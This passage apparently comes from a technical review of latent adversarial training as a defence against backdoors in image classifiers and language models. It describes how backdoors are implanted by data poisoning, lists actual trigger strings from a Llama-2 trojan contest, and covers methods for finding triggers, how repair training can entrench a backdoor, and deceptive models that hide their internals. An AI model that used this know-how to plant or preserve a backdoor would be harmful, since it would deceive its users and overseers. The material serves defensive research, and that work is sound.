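At $\epsilon = 2$ the adversary can reproduce the trigger's effect exactly, and training ends with the two labels tied. The correct label wins only with a larger $\epsilon$ or a loss that requires a positive margin. Clipping can prevent the adversary from reproducing the trigger's effect. If no neuron exceeds 1.2 on the clean batch, the adversary cannot raise $h$ above 1.2 even with $\epsilon = 2$. Training then stops at $w \approx 0.83$, and the triggered margin is about −0.67.

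A threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose the unit outputs $h$ when $h$ is above 1 and 0 otherwise. An adversary limited to 0.5 cannot activate the unit, so the loss stays at zero, $w$ stays at 3, and the triggered margin stays at −5, just as they would with no adversary. Even an adversary with $\epsilon = 2$ may fail if it follows gradients from zero, because the gradient is zero until $h$ passes 1. It would need a random start above the threshold.

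For LAT to remove a real backdoor by this route, and to be worth using in place of a search for the trigger, four premises must hold:

1. Searching through inputs cannot feasibly find the trigger.
2. A bounded change to the activations can produce the state that the trigger produces.
3. Training under that change alters the weights responsible for the backdoor.
4. The improvement carries over to the real trigger.

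### Can input search find the trigger?

An RSA-2048 trigger is designed so that a defender cannot find it. Ordinary triggers can be hard to find simply because there are so many candidates. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) used triggers made of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion ordered triples. Testing a million per second would take about four years, and a defender would not know that the trigger had three words or which bad behaviour to watch for.

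But this count assumes that only the complete trigger works. Microsoft found that single-token fragments can sometimes activate a backdoor, so searching through 50,000 single words might occasionally be enough. Other triggers are easy to type once someone thinks of them. Hubinger mentions the date as a simple clue a model could use to distinguish deployment from training, and the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor used it. This premise therefore holds for only some backdoors. Where it fails, a defender can find the trigger and train against it directly, so LAT loses its main advantage but doesn't harm the defence.

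In a comment on Jermyn's post, Zeyu Qin objected that finding the right internal change is no easier than finding the right input. It is easier in one respect, because activations are continuous and so can be searched using gradients, unlike words. The objection is stronger when the gradient is flat, as in the threshold example.

### Can a bounded change imitate the trigger?

In the worked example, $\epsilon$ had to match the distance between the clean and triggered activations. A defender without the trigger cannot measure that distance. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know no principled way to choose it. One neuron may typically vary by 0.1 and another by 10, whereas pixels all have similar ranges. The researchers tried a distance measure that corrects for this and found no clear difference in results.

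The choice of norm also matters because it determines whether the adversary can make a few large changes or many small ones. In a layer with 4,096 activations, one trigger might move a single activation by 2, and another might move every activation by 0.1. Under the $L_2$ norm, these changes have sizes 2 and 6.4, so a bound of 2 admits only the first. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, they have sizes 2 and 0.1, so a bound of 0.1 admits only the second. Like this $L_\infty$ bound, Jermyn's cap on each activation can exclude triggers that make one large change. If the RSA-2048 model uses one very large activation to represent the presence of the factors, a capped adversary must find many small changes in earlier layers that together produce that activation, and this could be as hard as finding the factors.

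Studies of how triggers act inside language models offer some evidence on which case is typical. *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examined Gaperon models, whose makers deliberately included backdoors in pretraining that switch the output from one language to another. The study used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. As Bouger and colleagues summarise the result, the attention heads (parallel units that carry information between token positions) that the trigger activates largely overlap with those that normally encode the output language. The trigger seems to reuse components the model already had for writing French or German.

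This favours LAT, because the state the trigger produces is then close to one that ordinary French text also produces. An adversary can reach it without leaving the normal range of activations, so clipping should not hinder the adversary much. Other findings also favour LAT. Bouger and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues (2025) in which disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads suppressed a backdoor. Kim and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that represents the backdoor, and BEEAR, another defence that perturbs activations, builds on the observation that triggers shift them in a fairly uniform way. If a backdoor occupies so few components or directions, a small perturbation in the right direction should be able to activate it, although an adversary still has to find that direction among thousands.

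The studies agree less about where in the network the backdoor sits. According to the same review, Lamparth and Reuel (2024) located backdoor mechanisms in early layers, while Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), comparing clean and poisoned Qwen2.5-3B models, found that the signs were concentrated in deeper layers and varied with the trigger's complexity. Another analysis, of the French trigger in an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, found a three-phase mechanism spread across the layers. A defender therefore has no single best layer to perturb. In an early layer, the perturbation has to imitate the trigger's own features well enough to activate everything downstream. Perturbing a later layer only requires imitating the effect of those features, but it leaves less of the network to retrain.

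Researchers could take apart all of these backdoors. Jermyn worried about models whose internal computations are effectively encrypted, so that no modest change to the activations has a predictable effect. He thought this was unlikely in models that are not trying to deceive anyone. But he believed that LAT could not fix a model that was already robustly deceptive, and that it would have to start early in training. Backdoors built with cryptography pose a similar problem even if the model is not deceptive.

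### Does training change the responsible weights?

In a control experiment, Bouger and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B eight backdoors and then continued training it on ordinary web text without triggers, which did not change the backdoors' success rates. When they included one backdoor's trigger in 1% of the samples, followed by the text's normal continuation, 20 training steps were more than enough to suppress that backdoor. Weights that do not change during training on clean text can therefore change quickly once something activates them, and LAT's perturbation is meant to activate them in place of the trigger.

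Activating the weights is not enough to remove the trojan, however, because training mostly changes whichever parameters lower the loss fastest. The worked example allowed only $w$ to change. If training can also adjust a threshold $t$, which starts at 0, the margin becomes $1 - w \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(h - t)$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the gradient on $t$ is at first six times as large as the gradient on $w$ (3 against 0.5). Training in small steps therefore raises $t$ to about 0.16 and barely changes $w$, which ends near 2.98. The perturbation no longer causes an error, but the triggered margin has improved only from −5 to about −4.47. The model has learned to ignore weak signals, much as adversarial training taught some of the *Sleeper Agents* models to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

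With $\epsilon = 2$, the triggered margin still reaches 0 because the perturbed and triggered states are the same, so any change that repairs one repairs the other. But $w$ ends near 2.28 and $t$ near 1.56, so the backdoor keeps most of its strength, with a higher threshold. A stronger trigger that raised $h$ to 3 would give a margin of about −2.28.

Where the perturbation is applied limits what training can change. If the units that detect the trigger lie in $f$, before the perturbation, they stay inactive on clean inputs and get no correction. Training can then change only the later weights that use their output, so the detector survives. Training also cannot simply disable heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French without harming the model's French. A perturbation on an English text may push the activations towards French while the training target remains English, but the same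 training data contains genuine French texts, whose target is French. The model has to learn when to act on the French signal, which is harder than learning to ignore it altogether.

Another reader of Jermyn's post asked whether LAT might push a model to scramble its internals, since that would also defeat the adversary. Stephen Casper replied that a model could do this actively only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them, which would be difficult. His answer addresses deliberate concealment, but the threshold example involves no intention. In that example, gradient descent makes the backdoor harder for the adversary to reach but leaves it working.

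### Does the improvement carry over to the real trigger?

If the perturbation covers the trigger's state exactly, the inequality given earlier determines the outcome. Usually the perturbation will only come close, and the outcome then depends on whether a repair for one internal state also works for another. Bouger and colleagues studied a related question by training models to ignore one trigger at a time and measuring what happened to the other backdoors.

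In Llama-3.1-8B, teaching the model to ignore its German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, as did removing the backdoors that forced upper-case or lower-case text. Removing a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. Removing other kinds of backdoors hardly affected the Bob backdoor or a similar one with the name Alice. To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how much each removal had changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward component. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the two removals required similar internal changes.

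These experiments used real triggers, so they are only indirect evidence about LAT, but they make the last premise more specific. Training against a latent perturbation should help against an unknown trigger to the extent that resisting both requires the same internal changes. An attacker's fixed sentence may share little with what a general perturbation disturbs, while a backdoor that redirects a common ability may share a good deal.

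Direct tests have given mixed results. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports much better removal of backdoors with unknown triggers when the adversary aims at a roughly specified bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues used an adversary with no such target. They usually found an improvement too, but in some of their language-model runs the training entrenched the backdoor further.

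## Untargeted latent adversarial training and implanted trojans

Casper and colleagues were the first to test LAT as a defence against backdoors. They released the first version of their study in March 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Their adversary is untargeted: it pushes the model away from the right output without aiming at any particular wrong one, so a defender can use it without guessing what the backdoor does. The experiments covered an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. LAT usually weakened the backdoors more than adversarial training (AT) did, but its advantage ranged from large to negligible, and AT did better in one experiment.

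### The procedure

All the experiments followed the same steps:

1. Fine-tune an existing model on poisoned data to implant eight backdoors.
2. Sweep over the layers and pick one where perturbations give good clean and robust performance.
3. Fine-tune the model on clean data. For each batch, use projected gradient descent to find a bounded change to the chosen layer's activations that raises the loss.
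4. Clip the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the batch, and update the weights towards the correct outputs.
5. Do the same clean fine-tuning with AT, and again with random latent perturbations of the same norm as LAT's.
6. Repeat the runs with different values of $\epsilon$, and test checkpoints from each run on clean inputs and on the implanted backdoors.

The random perturbations are a control. Any disturbance during training might weaken a backdoor, so the comparison tests whether it matters that an adversary chose the direction. It should matter a great deal if the backdoor depends on a single direction in activation space, because a random vector of length $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions typically has a component of only about $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ along any given direction. At one token position in Llama-2-7B, $d$ is 4,096, so random noise moves the activations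 about $\epsilon/64$ along the backdoor's direction, while an adversary could move them the full $\epsilon$. If noise worked as well as LAT, the benefit would probably not come from activating the backdoor.

### Results on the implanted backdoors

Casper and colleagues compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers.

| Model and data | Implanted backdoors | Where LAT perturbed the model | LAT compared with AT |
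|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4 patch triggers | After the last residual block | 68% greater gain in area |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4 natural-feature triggers | After the last residual block | 1.5% greater gain in area |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, descriptions of injuries | 8 mislabelled sentences | Layer 3 of 24 | 1.0% greater gain in area |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic-HH | 8 keyword triggers | Layer 4 of 32 | LAT better |
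| Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails | The same 8 keywords | Layer 4 of 32 | AT better |

The percentages refer to the area under the Pareto frontier. If AT increased this area by 10 units, a 68% greater gain would mean that LAT increased it by 16.8. But gains of 1 unit and 1.68 units would also give 68%, so the percentage doesn't show how large either gain was. It also doesn't mean that LAT disabled 68% of the backdoors.

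#### Image classification

The ResNet-50 image classifier had eight triggers. Four were artificial 64-by-64-pixel patches, and four were natural features that already appear in some photographs. Each trigger made the model give a randomly selected wrong label. Clean fine-tuning then lasted one pass through the ImageNet training set. Every checkpoint on the resulting frontiers came from LAT, even for the natural features, where its lead was tiny.

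The lead was probably small there because the clean training images contained the natural features too. If the trigger was a fork, for example, ImageNet already had correctly labelled photographs containing forks. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore supplied triggered examples, which a defender normally lacks, and every method benefited from them. The clean images are much less likely to contain anything like the artificial patches. AT is also poorly suited to patches, because a patch can completely change about 8% of the pixels in a standard 224 by 224 image, whereas AT with a small bound trains the model on much fainter changes.

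LAT got its best result when the researchers perturbed a layer near the end of ResNet-50, even though Jermyn had advised keeping the adversary away from the last few layers. After the perturbed layer, the network only averages the activations over image positions and applies one linear layer.

A short calculation shows what LAT does at this point. Let $\bar{h}$ be the averaged activations, and let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be the linear layer's weights for the correct label and for some wrong label. Leaving out constant terms, the correct label leads by $(u_y - u_t) \cdot \bar{h}$. With an $L_2$ bound and no clipping, the worst perturbation reduces this lead to

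$$(u_y - u_t) \cdot \bar{h} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n}}\,\|u_y - u_t\|_2,$$

where $n$ is the number of positions, 49 for a standard image. Training against the perturbation therefore requires the correct label to win by more on clean images, and it penalises large differences between the labels' weights. The model can satisfy this requirement most cheaply by spreading its reliance over many features. A patch that strongly activates only a few of them may then have less influence on the label.

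If this is how LAT weakened the patch backdoors, it may have left the earlier layers that recognise the patches largely intact. The backdoor accuracy would still improve, but LAT would have suppressed the backdoors rather than removed them.

#### Text classification

The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They implanted backdoors by adding eight mislabelled sentences to the training data, each repeated 250 times. For example, a sentence about an AI incident that killed everyone was labelled "non-injurious", and one about a robot doctor healing a patient was labelled "injurious". In adversarial training (AT), the adversary perturbed the word embeddings.

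These trojans are more like memorised exceptions than typical backdoors. A typical trigger changes the model's answer on any text that contains it, but here each trigger is a complete sentence that the model answers wrongly. The clean training data also contained many correctly labelled descriptions of deaths and recoveries. These share words and meaning with the eight sentences, so training on them would tend to correct the wrong answers even without an adversary.

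The researchers scored the classifier by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen injurious text above a randomly chosen non-injurious one. Four of the eight sentences actually describe injuries, which gives 16 pairs to rank. If the backdoor score covers only these sentences, changing the order of one pair moves it by 6.25 percentage points. The measure is so coarse that a 1.0% greater gain in area is weak evidence that LAT is better. LAT also supplied only some of the points on the frontier, and its advantage was in the middle, among the checkpoints that balanced clean and robust performance most evenly.

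#### Text generation

Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples to imitate pretraining on web text, which can contain both harmful and poisoned material. They poisoned 25 of the desirable examples for each backdoor, or 200 in total. The triggers were the NATO phonetic alphabet words from "alpha" to "hotel", each followed by a fixed nonsensical sentence. For instance, "charlie" led to a sentence about a stolen figurine and a grapefruit. The repair training used 10,000 desirable examples.

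The researchers ran the experiment twice, with the same backdoors but different conversations. The Anthropic-HH dataset contains pairs of chatbot answers in which people preferred one to the other, and BeaverTails contains answers labelled "harmless" or "harmful". LAT Pareto-dominated AT at removing the backdoors on Anthropic-HH, but AT dominated LAT on BeaverTails, even though LAT was better there at making the model forget ordinary harmful text. How well a method removes harmful behaviour that a developer can measure is therefore a poor guide to how well it removes a hidden backdoor.

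These tests measured the model's loss on the nonsensical sentences instead of how often it wrote them. A higher loss means that the model assigns a sentence a lower probability. This is a reasonable sign of forgetting, but the loss can rise a lot without much change in what the model writes. Suppose a triggered sentence has 15 tokens, and repair training raises the loss on each token from 0.05 to 0.5. The probability of each token falls from about 95% to 61%. If the model samples from these probabilities, it now produces the full sentence about once in 1,800 attempts, compared with about once in two before. If it always picks the most likely token, as many applications do, it still writes the full sentence every time, because the probability of each token is still above 50%.

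### Entrenchment

In some runs, the repair training lowered the loss on the nonsensical sentences, so the model became more likely to produce them. Casper and colleagues describe these backdoors as more entrenched. They saw this in both Llama experiments. LAT, AT and random noise could each cause it, depending on the settings and on when training stopped.

Because random noise had the same effect, entrenchment does not require an adversary. Clean training alone might cause it, but the comparison did not include plain fine-tuning. A later experiment makes this explanation more plausible. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* took five language models with backdoors that make them give harmful answers, and trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to prefer the better one. Without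 any latent attack, DPO did little to remove the backdoors, and it strengthened the backdoor in one model. A reward model judged the harmfulness of the answers, so this entrenchment was visible in the model's behaviour.

Part of the entrenchment in the Llama experiments could come from a general increase in the model's confidence. Suppose the next token in a nonsensical sentence has only one plausible alternative, and the model scores the right token 3 higher. The loss on that token is about 0.049. If further training widens the gap to 3.6 by making the model more confident about everything, the loss falls to about 0.027, although the model has learned nothing about the trigger. The backdoor would look more entrenched by this measure, but the model would usually write the same sentence as before.

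The placement of the poison may also have contributed, because the researchers put all of it in desirable examples and the repair training used only desirable examples. If the model had partly associated the nonsensical sentences with that kind of conversation, more training on such conversations could have strengthened them. This is unlikely to explain every case, because entrenchment also occurred with Anthropic-HH, where the preferred and rejected answers seem to have been very similar.

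Casper and colleagues compare their finding with Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, in which adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers better. However, the two measurements differ because the Llama experiments tested only the exact trigger sentences, and a model can become more selective about its trigger without becoming more likely to respond to the exact one.

Entrenchment is hard for a defender to detect, and the Pareto frontiers don't show it. Suppose two training runs have the same effect on clean performance, but one raises the loss on the backdoor by 2 and the other lowers it by 0.3. The frontier includes only the first run. A defender who doesn't know the trigger sees two equally good models and may choose the one with the entrenched backdoor. Choosing when to stop training is hard for the same reason. In the later Llama replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results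 Are Messy*, backdoors sometimes disappeared and then returned during ordinary fine-tuning, so stopping later isn't always safer.

### Choosing the layer and the perturbation bound

Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than AT and harder to configure. They settled on perturbing a relatively early layer in transformers and the first layer after the convolutions in convolutional image networks like ResNet-50. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to select and move information between token positions. Directly perturbing the residual stream consistently worked better.

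The most detailed evidence on layers comes from the DeBERTa classifier. To compare layers fairly, the researchers set the bound at a fixed proportion of the size of each layer's activations and averaged results over three training runs. Most early layers did relatively well, and layer 3 did best. But this comparison measured performance on ordinary text and on deceptive examples written by people, not on the implanted backdoors, so the best layer for removing a backdoor may be different.

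A defender also could not use the backdoors to choose a layer, because that would require knowing the triggers. The defender could instead implant a new backdoor and choose the settings that remove it. The Llama experiments suggest that this could mislead, because changing only the conversations reversed the ranking of LAT and AT on the same eight backdoors. The defender could also attack several layers at once, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* did with layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. This makes the result less dependent on a single choice, but the defender still has to choose the layers and the bounds.

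LAT also has an extra setting to tune, the choice of layer, which can inflate its score when methods are compared by their best results. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 5 runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9, so the method with 20 runs will appear about 0.7 points better. This effect is unlikely to explain the large lead on patch triggers, but it could matter for the leads of 1.0% and 1.5%.

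The normalised distance metric, which the researchers tested as a way of allowing for neurons' different ranges, scales the perturbation of each neuron by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of that neuron's activations within the batch:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \max(\delta_i \cdot \sigma_i,\, \alpha)),\, y_i\big).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, a neuron whose standard deviation is 0.1 moves by 0.05, and one whose standard deviation is 10 moves by 5. The constant $\alpha$ is meant to guarantee that every neuron can move by some minimum amount. The formula as written would also rule out negative changes, so the minimum presumably applies to $\sigma$, not to the perturbation itself.

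Casper and colleagues also made normalised versions of AT and random noise. They found no clear differences between the standard and normalised versions in any of the three tasks, so they combined the two in their main results. Unequal ranges therefore don't seem to be the main reason LAT is unpredictable. But the comparison used many values of $\epsilon$, and a normalised metric might still help a defender who can try only one value.

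### Does an untargeted attack reach the backdoor?

An untargeted adversary raises the loss in whatever way is easiest, which may have nothing to do with the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested this on a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers implanted a backdoor that made the model choose one particular class, then ran untargeted attacks on the input pictures. The attacks caused many errors, but these did not favour the backdoor's class. In the paper's example, the model mistakes a cat for a dog, and the attack may have used either the backdoor or features that the model normally associates with dogs.

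These attacks changed pixels, and latent attacks could behave differently. But if latent attacks also mostly cause ordinary errors, most of the training will go into correcting those errors, and the backdoor will weaken only where it shares weights with them. How often attacks cause ordinary errors instead of activating the backdoor should depend on the number of possible wrong answers. The injury classifier has two labels, so every successful attack produces the same wrong answer as a backdoor would, though not necessarily by the same internal route. The Llama model chooses from about 32,000 tokens at every step, and almost any wrong token raises the loss, so an untargeted attack on an ordinary conversation is unlikely to produce a sentence about a stolen figurine.

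Fixed-sentence backdoors may also be unusually hard to remove indirectly. The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors of Bouger and colleagues resisted indirect removal in all six of their models, not only in Llama-3.1-8B, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that such a backdoor may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. If so, the Llama experiments may underestimate how well LAT would work against a backdoor that changes the model's general behaviour, such as one that makes it write insecure code. The image and text classifier experiments may overestimate how well LAT works, since their clean data probably helped to correct some of the backdoors.

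Newer studies of backdoor removal use more realistic tests. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* implanted backdoors in versions of Gemma and Qwen with about 4 billion parameters, using three kinds of triggered behaviour and two kinds of trigger. It also included a backdoor that inserts a secret API key into code the model writes. It implanted backdoors both with LoRA and by training all the weights, then checked how each removal method affected the backdoor and the model's abilities, safety and ordinary output.

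No other group appears to have repeated the experiments of Casper and colleagues or tested untargeted LAT on backdoors of this kind. The largest model in those experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the same researchers later used targeted attacks.

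## Perturbations aimed at a known harmful behaviour

A defender who knows roughly what harm a backdoor would cause can aim the latent adversary at that harm rather than at mistakes in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues developed this variant, called targeted LAT, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (released in 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025). The defender still doesn't need the trigger, but must supply examples of the unwanted behaviour.

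### Separate targets for the adversary and the model

Each training example has three parts: a prompt $x_i$, a harmless completion $y_i$ and a harmful completion $\tilde{y}_i$. The adversary looks for the bounded change that makes the harmful completion most likely:

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

The model then learns to give the harmless completion with that change in place:

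$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\big).$$

Suppose a prompt asks how to make a bomb. An untargeted adversary could make a refusal unlikely by pushing the model into producing gibberish, and training against gibberish does little to teach the model to withhold the instructions. A targeted adversary has to push the model towards giving the instructions.

The new objective also changes what successful training would imply. Let $x_t$ be the prompt with the trigger, and suppose the trigger's effect on the activations, $f(x_t) - f(x)$, lies within the bound. Then

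$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_t)),\, \tilde{y}\big) \;\ge\; \min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

If no perturbation can make the harmful text probable, neither can the trigger. But the inequality applies only to the exact text $\tilde{y}$. A backdoor could produce the same instructions in other words, so the defence depends on the model generalising from the harmful examples it was trained on.

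### Prompt tokens, several layers and benign data

The adversary changes the residual stream only at the token positions of the prompt. It optimises for a harmful answer while the model trains on a refusal, so a change at the fifth word of the harmful answer would have no proper counterpart in the refusal. The restriction also makes the attack more like a trigger, which sits in the prompt and influences the answer through attention.

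Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own bound, than from perturbing one. They tried various combinations and settled on four evenly spaced layers. The results still depended on which layers were perturbed, the size of the perturbation and the dataset.

Training only on refusals under attack could teach a model to refuse everything. The full loss therefore includes a second term, computed on benign prompts with no perturbation. One option is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The other is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model:

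$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\;\|\;P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\big].$$

Suppose the reference model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. If the benign text contains the more likely word, the supervised fine-tuning loss falls from 0.36 to 0.11, which favours the change. The KL penalty rises from 0 to about 0.15, which discourages it. The researchers generally preferred the KL penalty in their jailbreak experiments, and suggest that it helps when the benign answers are worse than the model's own. For backdoors, they used a third kind of benign training, based on preferences.

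### Five models with backdoors from human feedback

The test models came from a contest described in *Competition Report* (2024). Rando, Croce and colleagues used RLHF to train five versions of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the data so that a secret string would turn the refusals off. Earlier work had found 5% sufficient, so these backdoors should be strong. The strings were "CalatheaOrnata", "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice", "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" and a jumble of digits and punctuation. Contestants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible.

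A separate reward model, trained on unpoisoned data, scored the answers and gave safer ones higher scores. On the contest's test questions, the five models' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.2 without a trigger and from −5.2 to −12.0 with one.

One contestant recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another trigger except for its exclamation mark, so unknown triggers can sometimes be found. But the top two entries both relied on comparing the five models, which had all started from the same base model. Tokens in a model's trigger tended to have embeddings that differed unusually from those in the other four. A defender who has downloaded a single suspicious model cannot make this comparison.

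### Preference training with and without LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned each of the five models with DPO, with and without LAT, for 1,024 steps on batches of 16. DPO compares how training has changed the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. With a perturbation $\delta$ in place, the margin in favour of the harmless answer is

$$m_i(\delta) = \beta \left[ \log \frac{P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)} - \log \frac{P_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)} \right],$$

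where $\beta$ is a constant. The model minimises $-\log \sigma(m_i(\delta))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The adversary minimises the same loss with the two answers swapped, $-\log \sigma(-m_i(\delta))$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a perturbation lowers the log-probability of the harmless answer by 10 while raising that of the harmful one by 20, a margin that started at 0 falls to −3. The model's loss is then about 3.05 and the adversary's about 0.05.

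With DPO, both losses depend only on the margin, so lowering the adversary's loss always raises the model's. Targeted LAT with DPO therefore has the same min-max form as untargeted LAT, and only the harmful answer in each pair makes it targeted.

The adversary perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of the 32. The pairs came from the "harmless" part of the Anthropic-HH dataset. To keep the models useful, the researchers interleaved this with unperturbed DPO on the "helpful" part. They then measured the average reward with the real trigger in the prompt:

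| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

With DPO alone, all five models still gave harmful answers when triggered. In the fifth model, DPO strengthened the "CalatheaOrnata" backdoor, and the average reward after training was −12.71. Adding LAT greatly improved the reward in all five models. The differences are many times larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

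These scores are hard to compare across studies. In the contest, the model with the digits-and-punctuation trigger averaged only −7.1 when triggered, compared with −12.90 here.

An average reward also doesn't show how many answers are still harmful. After LAT, the SpyL4bb model scored 3.92 without its trigger and 2.78 with it. If a tenth of the triggered answers were as harmful as before, scoring −6.95, and the rest scored 3.92, the average would be about 2.8. But the average could be the same if every answer were slightly less safe and none were seriously harmful. An attack success rate would distinguish these cases.

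The "ILoveAppleJuice" result is the weakest, with a gap of almost 4 points between clean and triggered rewards after LAT. Some of this gap may not come from the backdoor, because Rando and colleagues found that adding random strings to the prompts lowered this model's average reward from 3.33 to 0.80 before any repair. Testing the repaired model with random strings would show how much of the gap is specific to the trigger.

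The table also doesn't isolate the value of targeting, because it has no baselines with untargeted LAT or random noise. This adversary made DPO much more effective, but a less specific one might have achieved part of the same gain.

#### Effects on ordinary behaviour

Without the trigger, every model's reward rose during DPO, with or without LAT. With LAT, this reward was slightly lower than with plain DPO in some models, such as "CalatheaOrnata" (3.08 compared with 3.56), and slightly higher in "ILoveAppleJuice". The reward measures safety, so a model that refused every request might also score well.

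The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models scored about 46.5% with plain DPO and between 45.7% and 46.0% with LAT. MMLU can detect lost knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests in conversation. The researchers did measure this in the jailbreak experiments, where the repaired models still answered nearly all benign requests.

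#### Approximate triggers

A defender may have a string that sets off harmful answers without being the real trigger. To imitate this, Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training with strings from Cod, the contest's third-placed team. Cod had used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the best candidates, to find strings that made harmful answers more likely.

| Trigger | DPO with approximate trigger | DPO and LAT with approximate trigger |
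|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| Digits and punctuation | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −4.41 | 2.97 |

The approximate triggers clearly helped plain DPO in two models and made almost no difference in the other three. One possible reason is that a string can produce harmful answers without activating the backdoor. Cod's string for "ILoveAppleJuice" brought that model's reward down to −4.86 in the contest, nearly as low as the real trigger's −5.18, yet training against it barely weakened the backdoor. For the same model, the winning team found an even more harmful string that shared no tokens with the trigger. Such strings may be ordinary jailbreaks, which exploit weaknesses that no attacker planted.

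With LAT, the approximate triggers raised the triggered reward by a further 0.5 to 1.1 points in the four models where both results can be compared. The model with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" improved by about 0.5, although Cod's string for that trigger scored 0.30 in the contest and had not made answers harmful. This improvement may come from training on prompts with odd endings, not from any resemblance to the trigger. The model's MMLU score also fell to 44.1%, compared with 46.4% for plain DPO.

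### One perturbation for every prompt

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun et al., 2024) introduced another targeted defence at about the same time. The name stands for Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal, where "embedding" means the activations inside the network, not just the word vectors at its input. BEEAR looks for a single perturbation that makes the model misbehave on all prompts, instead of a new one for each prompt.

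The idea came from comparing activations with and without triggers in six backdoored models based on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The researchers plotted the activations at layer 9 of 32 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In each model, adding the trigger moved the prompts' activations in roughly the same direction. If a trigger shifts every prompt's activations by roughly the same vector, a defender can search for that vector without knowing the trigger text.

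The plots support this idea but don't measure it precisely. They compress thousands of dimensions into a few, which can hide differences between prompts. Adding any fixed phrase to every prompt might also shift the activations fairly uniformly. A common direction therefore doesn't identify a backdoor by itself, and BEEAR has to find one that also produces unwanted behaviour.

#### The algorithm

The defender needs $N$ harmful prompts, each with a safe answer $y_i^{s}$ and an unwanted one $y_i^{h}$, and $M$ ordinary prompts $x_j^{p}$ with good answers $y_j^{p}$. The inner problem finds the shared perturbation:

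$$\delta^{*}(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i^{h}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i^{s}\big) \Big].$$

The outer problem changes the weights so that the model behaves safely under the perturbation and stays useful without it:

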